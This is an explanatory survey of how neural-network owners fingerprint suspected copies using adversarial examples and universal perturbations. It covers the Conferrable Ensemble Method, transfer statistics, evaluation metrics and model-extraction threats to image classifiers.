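# Adversarial-example fingerprints that transfer to copies of a neural network but not to independently trained ones

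## How a copied network can be recognised from its mistakes

A neural network's fingerprint is a secret set of inputs and the network's answers to them. The network's owner sends these inputs to a suspected copy and counts how often its answers match. Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of copying, because any two good image classifiers will label a clear photograph of a panda correctly. The owner therefore looks for inputs that their own network gets wrong in an unusual way. A copy tends to make the same mistakes, while an independently trained network more often gives different answers. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) built a fingerprint for image classifiers from "conferrable" inputs, which cause the same mistakes in copies but not in other models. In 2022, Peng and co-authors built fingerprints from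 universal perturbations, each a single change that makes a model misclassify most inputs.

Model owners need such a test because of how companies sell access to their models. Customers send inputs through an online interface, usually paying per query, and see only the outputs. A competitor can use these inputs and outputs to train an imitation, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. If the competitor then sells the imitation through its own interface, the original owner, like any other customer, can only send inputs and see the outputs.

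Accusations of copying became common in 2026, but the evidence for them mostly did not come from fingerprints. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It traced the traffic through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, with some corroboration from industry partners. In July, US officials accused one of the three, Moonshot, of building its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of American models. According to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), researchers objected that the officials had given no justification, and a Moonshot employee pointed out that Kimi K3 came out only two weeks after the Anthropic model it had supposedly copied. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September,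 according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). A fingerprint tests the suspect model itself rather than tracing who sent queries, although most of the research on fingerprints concerns image classifiers far smaller than these language models.

### Boundaries and shared errors

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a long list of numbers, and returns a label. A classifier with three labels, panda, gibbon and bear, divides the space of all possible pictures into three regions, one for each label. The surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. A tiny change to a picture near the boundary between panda and gibbon can change its label from one to the other.

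An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. In the panda case, the owner starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly and adjusts the pixel values until the network labels it "gibbon". To a person the two pictures can look identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They wrote the search as an optimisation problem: for a picture x and a chosen label l, find the smallest change r such that the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l, while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. They solved it approximately, and for every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of their altered photographs, the network AlexNet labelled a variety of subjects "ostrich".

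Suppose the owner sends the altered panda to somebody else's classifier. If it returns "panda", the example has not transferred. If it returns "bear", the example has fooled the second model too, but caused a different error. If it returns "gibbon", both models have made the same mistake. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) formally defines this as targeted transfer, and it is the only outcome that counts as a match for the fingerprints discussed here.

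Requiring the same wrong label matters because independently trained networks share many weak spots. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small network that reads handwritten digits and fed them to a second, separately trained one, which got 20.3% of them wrong. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network, so degraded images alone don't explain the overlap. Networks agree on a specific wrong label less often than they both fail. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never produced the intended label on another model, but that optimising an example against several models at once greatly raises the rate. Targeted transfer is therefore only a clue to copying, unless the owner also chooses examples that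 fail to transfer to independent models.

### Two routes to a copy

The source model is the owner's network, and a derived model is any model that somebody makes from it. A derived model can be made in two quite different ways.

Someone who obtains the network's file through a leak or break-in can change its weights, the numbers set during training, by fine-tuning or pruning. Fine-tuning trains the network further on additional data, while pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Either method shifts the decision boundaries somewhat, but the changes start from the source model's boundaries, and the thief has a motive to stop before accuracy suffers.

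The other route, model extraction, needs no access to the file. The attacker sends many inputs to the source model, records its outputs and trains a new network on the pairs. Zhao and colleagues describe how attackers refine this in rounds, using earlier outputs to choose more informative inputs. Distillation is the general term for training one model to reproduce another's outputs, often its full list of probabilities rather than just its top label. Companies routinely and legitimately distil their own models into cheaper ones. An extracted network shares none of the source model's weights and can have a different architecture.

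Lukas and colleagues argue that an extracted model tends to inherit the source model's mistakes because it is trained to match the source model's labels, including the wrong ones. An independent model, trained for the same task without the source model's weights or answers, learns to match the true labels. The argument is plausible, but it supports only a tendency, since the attacker's queries may never come near the inputs where the source model errs. Detecting extraction has turned out to be much harder than detecting altered weights.

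Whether a model counts as a copy or as independent depends on how it was made, not on how closely it resembles the original. Two teams that train the same architecture on the same public dataset may end up with very similar networks, but each network is still independent of the other. Conversely, Lukas and colleagues define derived models recursively, so a copy of a copy still counts as derived, however much it differs from the original.

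### Generate and Verify

Lukas and colleagues split a fingerprinting scheme into two algorithms.

- Generate takes the source model M and its training data D. It returns n secret inputs, the fingerprint, and the labels that M gives to them, the verification key.
- Verify takes the suspect model's answers to those inputs and the verification key. It returns 1 if it classes the suspect as derived and 0 if not.

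The owner runs Generate with full access to the source model, including its weights (white-box access). When running Verify, the owner can only send the suspect model a limited number of queries (black-box access) and does not know its architecture, its training data or how it might have been copied. Some schemes require the suspect's probabilities or even its gradients, but many need only the top label.

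Lukas and colleagues assume that the attacker has the source model's weights, unlimited computing power and suitable data. The attacker lacks a full set of correctly labelled data, because anyone who had one would simply train a model honestly, but in some experiments the attacker has true labels for up to 80% of the data. The owner must keep the fingerprint secret from the attacker. *IrisFP* (2026) and *LiteGuard* (2026) assume a similar scenario, in which a thief modifies the stolen model before offering it through an interface. These scenarios assume an honest owner, but a dishonest claimant could craft inputs to accuse a model that they have no claim to.

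A single verification is simple arithmetic. Suppose the fingerprint holds 100 inputs and the suspect returns the source model's label on 88 of them. The agreement rate is

agreement rate = matches / inputs = 88 / 100 = 88%.

For fingerprints on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Lukas and colleagues set the threshold at 75% matches when no pixel value changes by more than 0.025. They state this as a limit of 25% on disagreement. The suspect matches on 88%, so the owner classes it as derived. With 74 matches, the owner would have classed it as independent.

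The 88% match rate has to be judged against how often independent models match, and it is not the probability that the model is a copy. Guessing among ten labels would give a match rate of about 10%, but the independent CIFAR-10 models in the same study agreed with the source model on more than half of the fingerprint on average, so the threshold has to be high. It rises with the size of the perturbation, from 63% for the smallest in the study to 87% for the largest, because larger perturbations also mislead independent models more often.

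To find a threshold, the owner trains some derived and some independent models and looks for a value that separates them. This is a weak point of the whole approach, because a handful of models has to represent all the models the owner would need to consider. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* that the number of such models is unlimited. If the real suspect differs from the models the owner trained, for example because its makers used better data or another training method, the threshold may be wrong.

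### What the test has to achieve

A usable fingerprint must flag derived models even after someone has tried to disguise them (robustness), and it must not flag independent models (uniqueness). Yang and colleagues explain the conflict between these properties in terms of distance from the decision boundary. If an altered panda image lies just across the boundary into the gibbon region, few independent models will share the error, but a little fine-tuning can shift the boundary past the image and remove the error. An image farther inside the gibbon region stays misclassified after such shifts, but independent models are also more likely to misclassify it.

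The test should also need few queries, because a large volume of odd requests can disrupt the suspect's service and reveal that the owner is testing it. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, compared existing schemes and found that most stop improving between 50 and 100 queries, though one of them was designed to use between 1,000 and 128,000.

The fingerprint inputs must pass for ordinary traffic, because the suspect's operator can refuse a query that looks like a test or return a random label. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to tell adversarial examples from normal pictures. For small perturbations it scored at most 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. An operator who relied on it would turn away many real customers to block a few test queries. This result is for one detector, and a better one could recognise the fingerprint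 inputs more reliably.

Watermarking is an older, related technique in which the owner adds a mark to the model, for instance by training it to give odd labels to certain images, which can reduce its accuracy. A fingerprint relies on errors the model already makes, so the owner can create one after training without changing the model. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include "invasive" fingerprints that the owner embeds in the model.

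### Scoring a fingerprint over many models

Godinot and colleagues point out that fingerprints, unlike watermarks, have no theoretical guarantee on the rate of false alarms, so researchers have to test their reliability by experiment. They collect derived and independent models that they did not use to make the fingerprint, and compare the agreement rates of the two groups. Yang and colleagues used 120 models of each kind in their main tests.

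The most common summary is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher agreement rate than a randomly chosen independent one. A value of 1.0 means every derived model scores above every independent one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but an owner who wants to accuse somebody has to pick one.

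To measure the true positive rate at 5% false positives, one sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags at most six of the 120 independent models, then reports the share of derived models that it still catches. Godinot and colleagues prefer this measure because a false accusation harms the owner who makes it.

A fingerprint can have a high AUC and still detect no copies at a low false positive rate. Suppose 100 derived models all agree with the source model on 80% of the fingerprint, while 90 of 100 independent models agree on 50% and the other ten on 90%. A random derived model agrees more often than a random independent one in nine out of ten comparisons, so the AUC is 0.90. But any threshold low enough to catch the derived models also flags those ten independent models, a false positive rate of 10%. At a 5% false positive rate, the fingerprint catches none of the derived models. Small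 experiments cannot test this properly, because with only ten independent models a single false alarm already amounts to 10%.

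## Making examples that only copies inherit

If copies tend to inherit the source model's errors, some small changes to a picture should mislead the source model and its copies but few other models. Lukas and colleagues call a picture changed in this way a conferrable adversarial example, meaning one that transfers, with its target label, to derived models but not to independent ones. How easy such examples are to find depends on how many weaknesses unrelated networks share.

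### Weaknesses that unrelated networks share

A picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a small change to the picture is a step in some direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular steps from the same picture each cause a network to make an error. A network with many such directions has a large adversarial region around the picture, and large regions from two networks are more likely to overlap than small ones.

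They started from the gradient, the direction in which the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises fastest. A step at an angle to the gradient also raises the loss, but by less. If a step needs at least a fraction c of the gradient's effect to cause an error, the largest possible number of perpendicular steps is

k = min(⌊1/c²⌋, d).

This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The fraction c is the cosine of the angle between each step and the gradient, and the squared cosines of k perpendicular steps cannot add up to more than 1, so kc² ≤ 1. When c is 0.15, up to 44 perpendicular steps are possible. The formula assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, which is only roughly true, so Tramèr and colleagues then tested the steps on actual networks.

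On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an average of 44 directions misled the network used to compute them, and 25 of these also misled a second network. With two convolutional networks, a design meant for images, 15 directions misled the first network and only 2 of them transferred to the second. These counts understate the overlap, because random mixtures of the directions misled the second network in 89% of cases for the first pair and 63% for the convolutional pair.

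Neither network in a pair had learned from the other, so the directions that failed to transfer, about 19 in one pair and 13 in the other, could be used to make a fingerprint. The study included no copies, so it didn't test whether a copy would inherit these directions. It also counted any wrong label as a success. A fingerprint match requires the same wrong label, which should make the overlap between independent models smaller.

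Some weaknesses come from the data and are useless for a fingerprint, because two models that share them may have nothing in common except the task. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with models that tell 3s from 7s. They shifted every picture a fixed distance towards the average picture of the other digit, without using any network. A person could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

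In the same study, the researchers also created an opposite case by altering two central pixels in every picture so that the product of their values was negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A linear classifier cannot use a product, so it ignored the mark, while a quadratic classifier came to rely on it. Both were still easy to fool, but examples crafted for one did not work on the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred without the mark. Accurate models can therefore have quite separate weaknesses if they learn different cues, although the researchers had to alter the data to get such a clear separation.

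Later work also connects shared weaknesses to what models learn from their data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes at least two causes of adversarial examples. One is a model's reliance on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change can destroy. These features are in the data, so any model trained on it can learn them. The other cause is sharpness in the loss landscape, meaning that the loss changes abruptly over a short distance. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose that attackers can exploit interference between concepts, which occurs because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Models with similar training data develop similar interference patterns.

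If that is right, an owner with private training data is more likely to find distinctive errors than one who used a public dataset. Pretraining, the general training a network gets before anyone adapts it to a task, also matters. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer. Two companies that adapt the same public network may therefore make the same errors even if neither copied the other.

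### How much a copy inherits

In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether networks trained from another network inherit its adversarial examples. They trained a large network, the teacher, to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained smaller networks that all shared one design. Some learned partly from the teacher ("distilled students"), and another learned only from the true labels (an "independent student"). Finally, they altered 5,000 photographs to fool the teacher and showed the students the roughly 85% that succeeded.

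With a ResNet50 network as teacher and the smaller ResNet18 as student, the pictures fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52%, depending on the distillation method. To check whether distillation had just made the students more fragile, the researchers ran a control in another teacher-student pair, using pictures made to fool an unrelated network. These fooled distilled and independent students at similar rates, so the extra errors in the main test came from the teacher.

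The effect is real but small. On a fingerprint of 100 pictures, chance alone moves a rate near 44% by about five points, which is as large as the difference the owner is looking for. There was no increase when the teacher was a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the convolutional student's. As in the MNIST study, any change of label counted, so the experiment does not show how often a student repeated the teacher's particular mistake.

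Ojha and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the inheritance. A teacher's outputs carry information about how far each picture lies from the decision boundaries, so a student that matches these outputs partly reconstructs the boundaries. A thief who sees only the top label would then learn less about the boundaries and copy fewer of the errors. In either case, the owner has to search for conferrable adversarial examples rather than use arbitrary ones.

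### The conferrability score

To search for such examples, the owner needs a number that measures how conferrable an input is. For an input x and a target label t, Lukas and colleagues first define transfer to a group of models:

Transfer(group, x; t) = share of models in the group that give x the label t.

The conferrability score combines this share for the derived models and for the independent ones:

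Confer(x; t) = Transfer(derived, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(independent, x; t)).

An altered panda image scores 1 × 0 = 0 if every model labels it "gibbon", and it also scores 0 if no model does. It scores 1 only if all copies label it "gibbon" and no independent model does. Because the score is a product, strong transfer to copies cannot make up for equally strong transfer to independent models.

The published averages for CIFAR-10 models that played no part in making the examples are far from this ideal:

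| Largest change to a pixel value | Derived models that agree | Independent models that agree | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.98 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and a change of 0.15 is about 38. The larger change raises agreement by 13 percentage points among derived models but by 33 among independent ones, so it transfers better to both groups but makes them harder to tell apart.

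Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on MNIST help explain the pattern. They moved pictures of digits in adversarial directions and recorded where each network changed its answer. The first network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original picture (in Euclidean distance), while the gap between its boundary and a second network's was only 0.32. A step of 1.7 therefore has a fair chance of fooling only the first network, while a step of 5, the size they used in their attacks, usually carries the picture past both boundaries. The gap widened to 0.63 if the second network had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool, but a step of 5 is still easily long enough to cross both boundaries.

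These distances are averages, and for some pictures the second network's boundary is closer than the first's in the direction of the perturbation. No step in that direction will fool only the first network, so just shrinking the perturbation helps little. The owner has to search for directions in which the independent models' boundaries are far away and the copies' boundaries are close.

Lukas and colleagues use a decision threshold of 63% for the smallest perturbation and 87% for the largest, each about halfway between the two groups' averages in the table. The distance from the threshold to either average shrinks from about 21 points to 11 or 12, so an unusual suspect is more likely to be misclassified when the perturbation is large.

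### The Conferrable Ensemble Method

An owner cannot easily use the score to guide a search. The score counts labels, so it stays constant, with zero gradient, until a change to the pixels flips some model's answer. Lukas and colleagues designed the Conferrable Ensemble Method (CEM) for this search. It uses averaged probabilities instead, which vary smoothly as the pixels change.

The owner first trains 18 derived models using the source model's answers and 18 independent models using the true labels. Earlier researchers had optimised adversarial examples against several models at once to make them transfer more widely. CEM adds a second set, the independent models, which the examples should not fool.

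Next, CEM averages the output probabilities of each group for the altered picture x′:

Surr(x′) = average of Dropout(S(x′)) over the derived models S

Ref(x′) = average of Dropout(R(x′)) over the independent models R

The names come from the paper's terms for the two groups, "surrogate" and "reference". Dropout sets a random 30% of the values to zero at each step, which stops the search from relying on the exact output of any single model.

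The two averages then go into one ensemble output, which has a value for each label:

M_E(x′) = softmax(Surr(x′) × (1 − Ref(x′)))

The method multiplies the values label by label, and softmax turns the products into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose that, for the altered panda, the derived models on average give "panda" a probability of 0.10, "gibbon" 0.80 and "bear" 0.10, while the independent models give 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The products are 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 for "panda", 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for "gibbon" and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for "bear". After softmax the values are about 0.27, 0.45 and 0.28. "Gibbon" is highest because the derived models give it a much higher average probability than the independent models do.

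The search then looks for the altered picture with the lowest loss. If x₀ is the original picture and M the source model, the loss is

L(x₀, x′) = α·H(1, max_t M_E(x′)_t) − β·H(M(x₀), M(x′)) + γ·H(M(x′), Surr(x′)).

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the second of two sets of probabilities predicts the first. It is small when they agree and large when the second gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under the first. The weights α, β and γ set the relative importance of the three terms.

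The α term falls as the highest value in the ensemble output rises, so minimizing it pushes the image towards a label that copies output and independent models do not. The owner does not have to choose this label in advance, because the maximum is taken over all labels.

The β term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the source model's output for the altered picture moves away from its output for the original. This makes the result an adversarial example. Without the term, the search could produce a picture that the source model and its copies label correctly and only the independent models get wrong.

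The γ term is small when the source model and the average derived model give the same answer. Without this term, the derived models could all classify an example as "gibbon" while the source model classified it as "bear". The owner would then record "bear" in the verification key, and actual copies would fail the test.

CEM minimises this loss with Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts its step size separately for each value. Adam normally changes a network's weights during training, but here it changes the pixels and keeps all the networks fixed. No pixel may move further from its original value than the perturbation limit allows.

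Finally, the owner keeps only examples with a conferrability score of at least 0.95. When the score is computed by counting labels on the 18 derived and 18 independent models, an example passes only if every derived model gives it the target label and no independent model does. A single exception in either group lowers the score to 17/18, or about 0.944.

The score depends on how the three terms are weighted. At a perturbation limit of 0.025, Lukas and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.40 with equal weights and 0.49 with the best weights they tried. (The 0.49 in the table above is for the smaller limit of 0.01.) Tuning therefore helps noticeably, but the score is still only about halfway to the ideal. The best of several settings also tends to look slightly better than it is, because luck partly determines which one scores highest.

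### Why the scores drop on new models

The examples had almost perfect conferrability scores on the models in the training ensemble, but the highest average in the table above was 0.49 for models outside it. The examples had overfit to the ensemble, much as a network can do well on its training data and worse on new data. The search found pictures that separate copies from independent models among these 36 networks, but only some of the differences it relied on hold for copies and independent models in general.

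An owner who judged a fingerprint by its score on the ensemble would greatly underestimate how often it matches independent models. Suppose that any independent model has a 42% chance of agreeing with the source model on a given picture, the average at the smallest limit. If the models' answers were unconnected, all 18 models in the ensemble would disagree with the source by chance on about one picture in 18,000. But CEM can adjust the roughly 3,000 values in a CIFAR-10 picture against those same 18 models until they all disagree.

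Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, give a mathematical account of this kind of overfitting. An attacker wants an example z with a high average loss L_P(z) over all the models it might meet, but can only compute the average L_E(z) over the N models at hand. They define the transferability error as the amount by which the chosen example falls short of the best possible one on L_P, and they prove that

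transferability error ≤ 2 × (largest difference between L_P and L_E over all inputs).

If the ensemble represents the wider population well, an example that works well on it will work nearly as well elsewhere. Yao and colleagues derive an upper bound whose main terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models in the ensemble, so halving the bound takes about four times as many models. The bound is also tighter when the models are less dependent on one another, so 18 networks that differ in design are more useful than 18 near-duplicates.

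Their experiments support the advice to use more models. They trained 54 small networks with different architectures, data transformations and regularisation, then attacked a larger ResNet-18 using up to 18 of them at once. The success rate rose with the number of models used. The theory covers a single population of models, all of which the attacker wants to fool. CEM uses two populations and aims for opposite results on them, so the same reasoning would have to hold for each group's average separately. That seems likely, but the proof does not cover it.

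Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much each additional model contributes. They crafted targeted examples against ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers, with a limit of 8/255 (about 0.03) on the change to any pixel, and tested them on classifiers outside the ensemble. The share of examples that produced the target label followed

success rate = a·log T + C,

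where T is the number of models, and a and C are constants that depend on the setting. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same amount. If this held for CEM's derived models, going from 18 to 36 would help about as much as going from 9 to 18 had done, for twice as many additional networks. How well a larger set of independent models would prevent unwanted transfer is a different question, which the formula does not address.

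Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models increasingly conflict as an ensemble grows. With common optimisers, the average gradient can shrink to zero, which stalls the search. Methods that align the gradients more closely avoided this. CEM also combines the outputs of dozens of models, and it tries to move half of them in the opposite direction from the other half, so an owner who enlarges the ensemble might also need a different optimiser.

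The fingerprint is still useful despite overfitting. The owner judges a suspect by its agreement over many inputs, and the group averages of 85% and 42% are far enough apart to distinguish the groups if individual models stay close to their group's average. Lukas and colleagues separated the groups perfectly in their own tests, with an AUC of 1.0. But to estimate the margin between the groups, an owner needs more derived and independent models than the 36 in the ensemble.

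### The cost of the ensemble

Training these networks is the most compute-intensive part of CEM. Lukas and colleagues used 36 for CIFAR-10 and 29 for ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with 32-by-32-pixel images. They describe the training as a one-time effort, because once the fingerprint is made, the owner can test any number of suspect networks with a few queries each.

When the owner releases a new version of the source model with different weights, its copies will learn from different answers, so the ensemble needs new derived models. The independent models can be reused as long as the task stays the same. Training an ensemble of small image classifiers takes modest computing power, but an owner whose network took weeks to train on expensive hardware might not be able to afford dozens of comparable ones. Smaller substitutes could have different weaknesses from the full-size networks that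 the fingerprint has to tell apart.

Taking more than one model from each training run can reduce the computation needed. *LiteGuard* does this with checkpoints, snapshots of a network's weights that developers save as training proceeds. It adds snapshots from the source model's training to the derived group and snapshots from independent runs to the independent group, which takes almost no extra computation. In runs of 120 passes through the training data, *LiteGuard* got its best results by starting to collect snapshots somewhere between pass 35 and pass 85. Earlier snapshots gave almost random answers, while those from the end of the run were nearly identical to the finished network.

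*LiteGuard* needed fewer trained models than MetaV, an older method that trains its fingerprint inputs together with a network that reads a suspect model's outputs. On predicting the properties of molecules, *LiteGuard* reached an AUC of 0.858 with two trained models per group, against 0.849 for MetaV with ten. With five per group, its AUC rose to 0.944, nearly equal to MetaV's with thirty. The snapshots account for only part of the improvement, since *LiteGuard* also replaces MetaV's single large reader with a small one for each input, which leaves fewer parameters to overfit.

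It is uncertain how much snapshots would save for conferrable examples, because neither method uses CEM's loss and both learn from a suspect's full output, whereas CEM's test needs only its top label. Snapshots also vary less than separate models do. Those from one independent run share the same architecture and training data, but according to Yao and colleagues' theory, the models should depend on each other as little as possible. In the derived group, a snapshot of the source model may resemble a copy with slightly altered weights, but it is a poor substitute for an extracted model trained from scratch on the source model's outputs.

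## Fingerprints from one perturbation that fools a model on most inputs

The Conferrable Ensemble Method searches for a separate perturbation for every picture and needs dozens of trained networks to guide the search. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use a single perturbation, which they compute on the source model alone. They add it to many pictures and record how a suspect model's outputs change. They also train ten other networks per source model, but only to learn how to compare the outputs.

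### Universal adversarial perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for a classifier k and a distribution μ of pictures. A fixed pattern v of pixel changes is universal if

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for a picture x drawn from μ.

ξ limits the size of the pattern, and δ is the largest share of pictures that may keep their label. With δ = 0.2, adding v must change the label of at least 80% of pictures. Any new label counts, so this definition is looser than that of targeted transfer.

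The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If v already changes the model's label for a picture, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that moves the picture across a decision boundary, adds it to v, and trims v if it has grown beyond ξ. It repeats the pass until v fools the model on enough of the pictures.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the search on six ImageNet networks, using 10,000 training pictures and changing no pixel by more than 10 of the 255 brightness levels. The resulting patterns changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation pictures, which the search had not used. A pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the validation pictures.

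A network has many such patterns. When the researchers shuffled the pictures and reran the search, they got a different pattern each time. The cosine similarity between any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. An owner whose pattern leaks can therefore compute a new one. However, GoogLeNet gave most of the perturbed pictures one of a few wrong labels, so 100 pictures perturbed this way may provide less information about a network than 100 separately designed ones would.

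### Why one pattern can fool a model on so many pictures

The explanation starts with the shortest route from each picture x to the decision boundary, which the 2016 study calls r(x). The shortest route to a surface meets it at a right angle, so r(x) is a normal to the boundary and records which way the boundary faces near that picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled these normals to length 1 and placed them side by side in a matrix:

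N = [r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖].

They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by singular value, a measure of how much of the normals lies along each direction. If a classifier had one flat boundary, all the normals would lie along a single line and only one singular value would be nonzero. If the normals pointed in random directions, the values would fall slowly. For the network CaffeNet, the values fell quickly, which suggests that most normals lie in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of pictures.

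To test whether this subspace explains UAPs, the researchers drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 directions and added it to new pictures. This changed the model's label for nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the full space changed 10%, and an optimised UAP of that length changed 85%.

A shorter perturbation is enough when the normals to the boundary lie in fewer dimensions. Suppose every picture lies at distance 1 from the boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. A random vector of length ρ in that subspace typically has a component of about ρ/√m along any one normal. This component must be at least 1 to reach the boundary, so ρ has to be about √m. That is 10 for m = 100, but about 390 for a full space of 150,000 pixel values, roughly the size of an input to these networks. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*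 (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues prove a version of this result for locally flat boundaries, provided that one may either add or subtract the vector.

The same analysis shows that both the normals and the bending of the boundary help explain UAPs. Where a boundary bends towards a picture, a smaller step crosses it. The researchers looked for directions in which the boundary of a small CIFAR-10 network bends this way near many pictures, and 100 pictures were enough to find the subspace of these directions. Random vectors from that subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation pictures, about as many as the optimised search did. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer. Peng and colleagues therefore simplify somewhat when they describe UAPs as lying in the subspace of normals. A copy that inherits a UAP has to reproduce how the boundary bends as well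 as which way it faces.

*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) later gave a theorem explaining why the leading directions of a classifier's gradients contain successful perturbations. Not every network has this structure. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that random vectors from the span of the top five directions changed 36% of labels in an undefended model but only 1.7% in an adversarially trained MNIST model, whose singular values fell more slowly. This suggests that adversarial training would weaken the fingerprint.

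Milder retraining leaves a network vulnerable to new perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F for five more passes on data that included perturbed pictures. A newly computed UAP then fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. This doesn't help the owner of a fingerprint much, because the owner has to keep using the old perturbation, and the 76.2% is not a measure of how well that one still works.

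### Does a copy keep the subspace?

Peng and colleagues expect extraction to preserve the global features of a model's boundary better than the local ones. Someone who extracts a model redraws its boundary from a limited number of answers, so the boundary's exact position near any given picture can easily change. An ordinary adversarial example depends on that position near one picture, while a UAP depends on how the boundary runs near thousands of pictures at once.

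They checked the local half of the argument with points almost exactly on the source model's boundary. They found each one by blending pictures from two classes and adjusting the proportions until the model's two highest probabilities differed by less than a millionth. Extracted copies gave clearly unequal probabilities at the same points, so their boundaries did not pass through them.

For the global half, they cite earlier work showing that an extracted model's gradients are statistically dependent on the source model's. They argue that independent models get their decision boundaries from separate training processes, so their UAP subspaces are also independent of each other.

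That last claim is too strong. None of the six networks in the 2016 ImageNet experiments had learned from another, but a UAP computed on one changed between 39% and 74% of labels on the others. The pattern for VGG-19 fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of pictures and its close relative VGG-16 on 73.5%. The 2017 analysis also found that pairs of different networks share some of the directions in which their boundaries bend. An attacker can also optimise for such overlap. Huang, Erfani and colleagues did this in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) with CLIP encoders, which match pictures with text, and their single perturbations also fooled encoders they had not used in the search.

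A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, in which independent models share part of the source model's subspace and derived models share more. The fingerprint then depends on the size of this difference, which Peng and colleagues measured directly.

### The singular-value test

They computed many UAPs for the source model and used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, …, bᵣ along which these UAPs lie. They then computed equally many UAPs for a suspect. If u₁, …, u_L are the source model's UAPs and w₁, …, w_L the suspect's, the inconsistency between the two models is

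Σₘ [ Σᵢ (wᵢ · bₘ)² − Σⱼ (uⱼ · bₘ)² ]².

The term (wᵢ · bₘ)² is the squared length of the part of wᵢ that lies along direction bₘ. Each inner sum measures how much of one model's perturbations lies along that direction. The formula squares the difference between the two models' sums for each direction, then adds up these squares over all directions.

Suppose there are only two directions, and the source model's perturbations have 90 units along the first and 10 along the second. A derived model with 80 and 20 units has an inconsistency of 10² + 10² = 200. An independent model with 73 and 27 units has an inconsistency of 17² + 17² = 578, almost three times as much.

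Peng and colleagues found a ratio of about that size on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The inconsistency was three times smaller for derived models than for independent ones. But the formula squares the differences, so the distance between the profiles is only about √3, or 1.7, times smaller. The derived and independent models in the example are also not very far apart.

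The test does not quite establish a shared low-dimensional subspace either. Peng and colleagues generated as many UAPs per model as a picture has pixels, 784 for Fashion-MNIST, and report that the resulting matrix had full rank. Its directions therefore span the entire space of pictures, and no perturbation can lie outside it. The test instead compares how each model's perturbations spread over those directions. This comparison is still relevant to copying, and derived models followed the source model's main directions more closely.

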